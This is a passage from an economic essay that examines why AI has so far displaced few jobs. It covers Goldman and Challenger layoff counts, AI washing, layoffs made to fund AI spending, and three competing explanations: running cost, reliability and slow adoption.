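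All the measures of exposure miss differences between jobs with the same title. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), the economist Jason Furman draws on his own career to compare two White House offices that hire similar young economists. One mostly writes analysis, and he thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its 35 people did. In the other, junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, which AI can't do. An exposure score for "economist" would treat both offices alike.

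### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the layoffs in a month like September. The count includes only layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI, so it omits jobs lost when companies don't replace people who leave. Goldman's model of net employment in affected industries put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

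The count can also be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, says in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that a chief executive would much rather tell investors the world is changing than admit to bad management.

The monthly figures look suspicious for the same reason. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October. AI's abilities and prices didn't change enough over the summer to explain a 97% drop. The count probably depends a lot on a few large announcements and on which reasons companies find it useful to give.

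Goldman has become more confident that AI is affecting jobs. In December 2025 it considered AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven. A year later its economist Sarah Dong wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The impact is limited to a few fields, mainly marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs.

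### Jobs lost to pay for AI

Companies may have made some of these layoffs to help pay for AI, even though AI isn't doing the laid-off workers' jobs. Meta cut about 10% of its staff in 2026 and told employees in a memo that the cuts were partly meant to offset its other investments. Meta is one of the biggest builders of data centers.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who cost $200,000 each. If it spends another $200 million a year on AI infrastructure, it can keep its profit from falling by cutting 1,000 of them. Their colleagues take on some of the work and the rest goes undone. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, made this point in April when he said that AI was replacing the money for these roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves.

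In this case, a higher AI cost leads to more job cuts, the opposite of what Hanke's argument predicts. If the same infrastructure cost only $100 million, the company would need to cut 500 people instead of 1,000, though it might also respond to the lower price by building twice as much. So the high cost of AI discourages employers from using it to replace workers on the same task, but it can also lead to layoffs when AI and wages come out of the same budget.

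Nobody seems to know how common this is. Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs* (2025) summarizes a note in which Goldman found that companies announcing layoffs in 2025 had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower profit growth, than others in their industry. That fits the idea that they cut jobs because they needed the money, but the spending may not have been on AI.

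Spending on data centers also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to them has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022, more than all the layoffs it counted. But few laid-off graphic designers become electricians, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

### Three explanations for the small effect

Why hasn't AI replaced more people? The main candidates are that it costs too much to run, that it isn't reliable enough, and that companies adopt it slowly. These overlap, because an unreliable AI is expensive to use if someone has to check everything it does. "Cost" here means the cost of running the AI, since that is what Hanke's water, power and chips affect. Each explanation makes different predictions:

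| Explanation | Which jobs go first | What happens if running AI gets ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs too much to run | Well-paid work that needs few tokens | Many more jobs go, fairly quickly |
| AI isn't reliable enough | Work where mistakes are cheap or easy to catch | Little changes until AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Companies adopt slowly | Jobs at tech firms, and jobs that companies can leave unfilled | Little changes until companies reorganize or a recession forces them to |

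The price prediction is the easiest to check, because the price of the same AI work has already fallen several-fold a year on many tests. 凤凰网 reports McCrory's estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025. If running costs had been the main thing protecting jobs, one would expect some sign that AI was replacing more workers. The gap for young workers widened by four points in a year, but overall employment hardly changed.

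This is evidence against the cost explanation, but it doesn't refute it. If the cost of using AI for a task fell from a hundred times that of a person to ten times, employers still wouldn't switch. That could be true of long and difficult work, but it is much less plausible for customer letters or the software tasks in METR's tests, where inference already costs a small fraction of what people cost.

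The cost explanation also fits poorly with which workers have been affected. If AI uses the same number of tokens for a task no matter who did it before, an employer saves the most by replacing the best-paid person. Yet the losses have fallen on the youngest workers, who are usually paid the least. Junior workers do different tasks from senior ones, but that difference supports the reliability explanation. The Stanford economists found that young people lost ground in work that relies on what textbooks and manuals teach. Such work is easier for AI to get right and for a senior colleague to check. Slow adoption also fits the pattern, because the easiest way to reduce a workforce is not to hire, which mostly affects young people.

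### What adoption figures suggest

Most American business establishments do not use AI. The Census Bureau found that 25.0% do, and another 28.2% expect to within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. More than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months, while growth in use has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The price of tokens is unlikely to explain this. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $11.38 a month on AI for each employee, about the cost of 23 minutes of work at $30 an hour. Eliminating that expense would give the firm no obvious reason to dismiss anyone.

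The difference between large and small firms suggests that set-up costs matter, as they did in Thompson's vision study. Cost in this wider sense may well hold back adoption, but that supports Thompson's argument more than Hanke's.

Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation either, because many companies that have AI get little from it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. Rogelberg cites a PwC figure that 56% of companies were getting nothing out of AI. AI may often fail at the work, or companies may have bought it without changing how they operate. The bills may also have cancelled out the savings, which would support Hanke. A survey question about profit can't distinguish between these explanations.

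McCrory puts much of the blame on how companies are organized. At Harvard in September, he said that AI needs context as well as ability, and that large firms keep the necessary data behind internal barriers (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, roughly "Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the AI future"). Companies have to pay for reorganization before they see any benefit, so productivity may dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. But his July essay emphasized reliability more. No occupation in O\*NET has all of its tasks done by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

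The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees that checking matters, and argues that supervision and verification are becoming a larger share of work as the rest shrinks. The political writer Richard Hanania thinks jobs survive because managers like having people to boss around and want someone to share the blame when things go wrong. Cheaper tokens and better models would not change those motives much.

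Surveys that ask companies why they don't use AI could help show whether cost is the reason, but they have produced little evidence so far. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2023–24, the most common answer was that AI didn't apply to their business. That was nearly three years ago, before AI agents were very useful. The answer is also ambiguous, because an owner who has never priced an AI system might give it whether the system would be too expensive or would save a lot of money.

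A recession may provide a better test. Goldman's Joseph Briggs, who estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, finds that most job losses from automation happen in downturns. Routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, shrank as a share of American jobs in each of four recessions since 1980 and never regained that share. If AI's price stays about the same in the next recession and companies still replace many people with it, then price wasn't what stopped them before.

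### Whether any study isolates cost

None of these employment studies shows whether cost is why job losses have been limited. They compare occupations by what AI can do or how people use it, not by what it costs to run. Their results could look the same for an occupation where AI is cheap but doesn't help as for one where it works very well but is expensive. The studies that do measure cost, such as Thompson's work on computer vision and METR's software tests, don't track what happened to jobs.

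To isolate the effect of cost, a researcher would need the price of AI to change for some companies but not others while its abilities stayed the same. Anthropic's switch from flat fees to per-token pricing may have come close, since it raised some business customers' bills much more than others'. Hanke's explanation would have direct evidence if the companies with the biggest increases then hired more people than similar companies with smaller increases. Uber is only one company, but it doesn't seem to have given work back to people when its AI bill grew too large.
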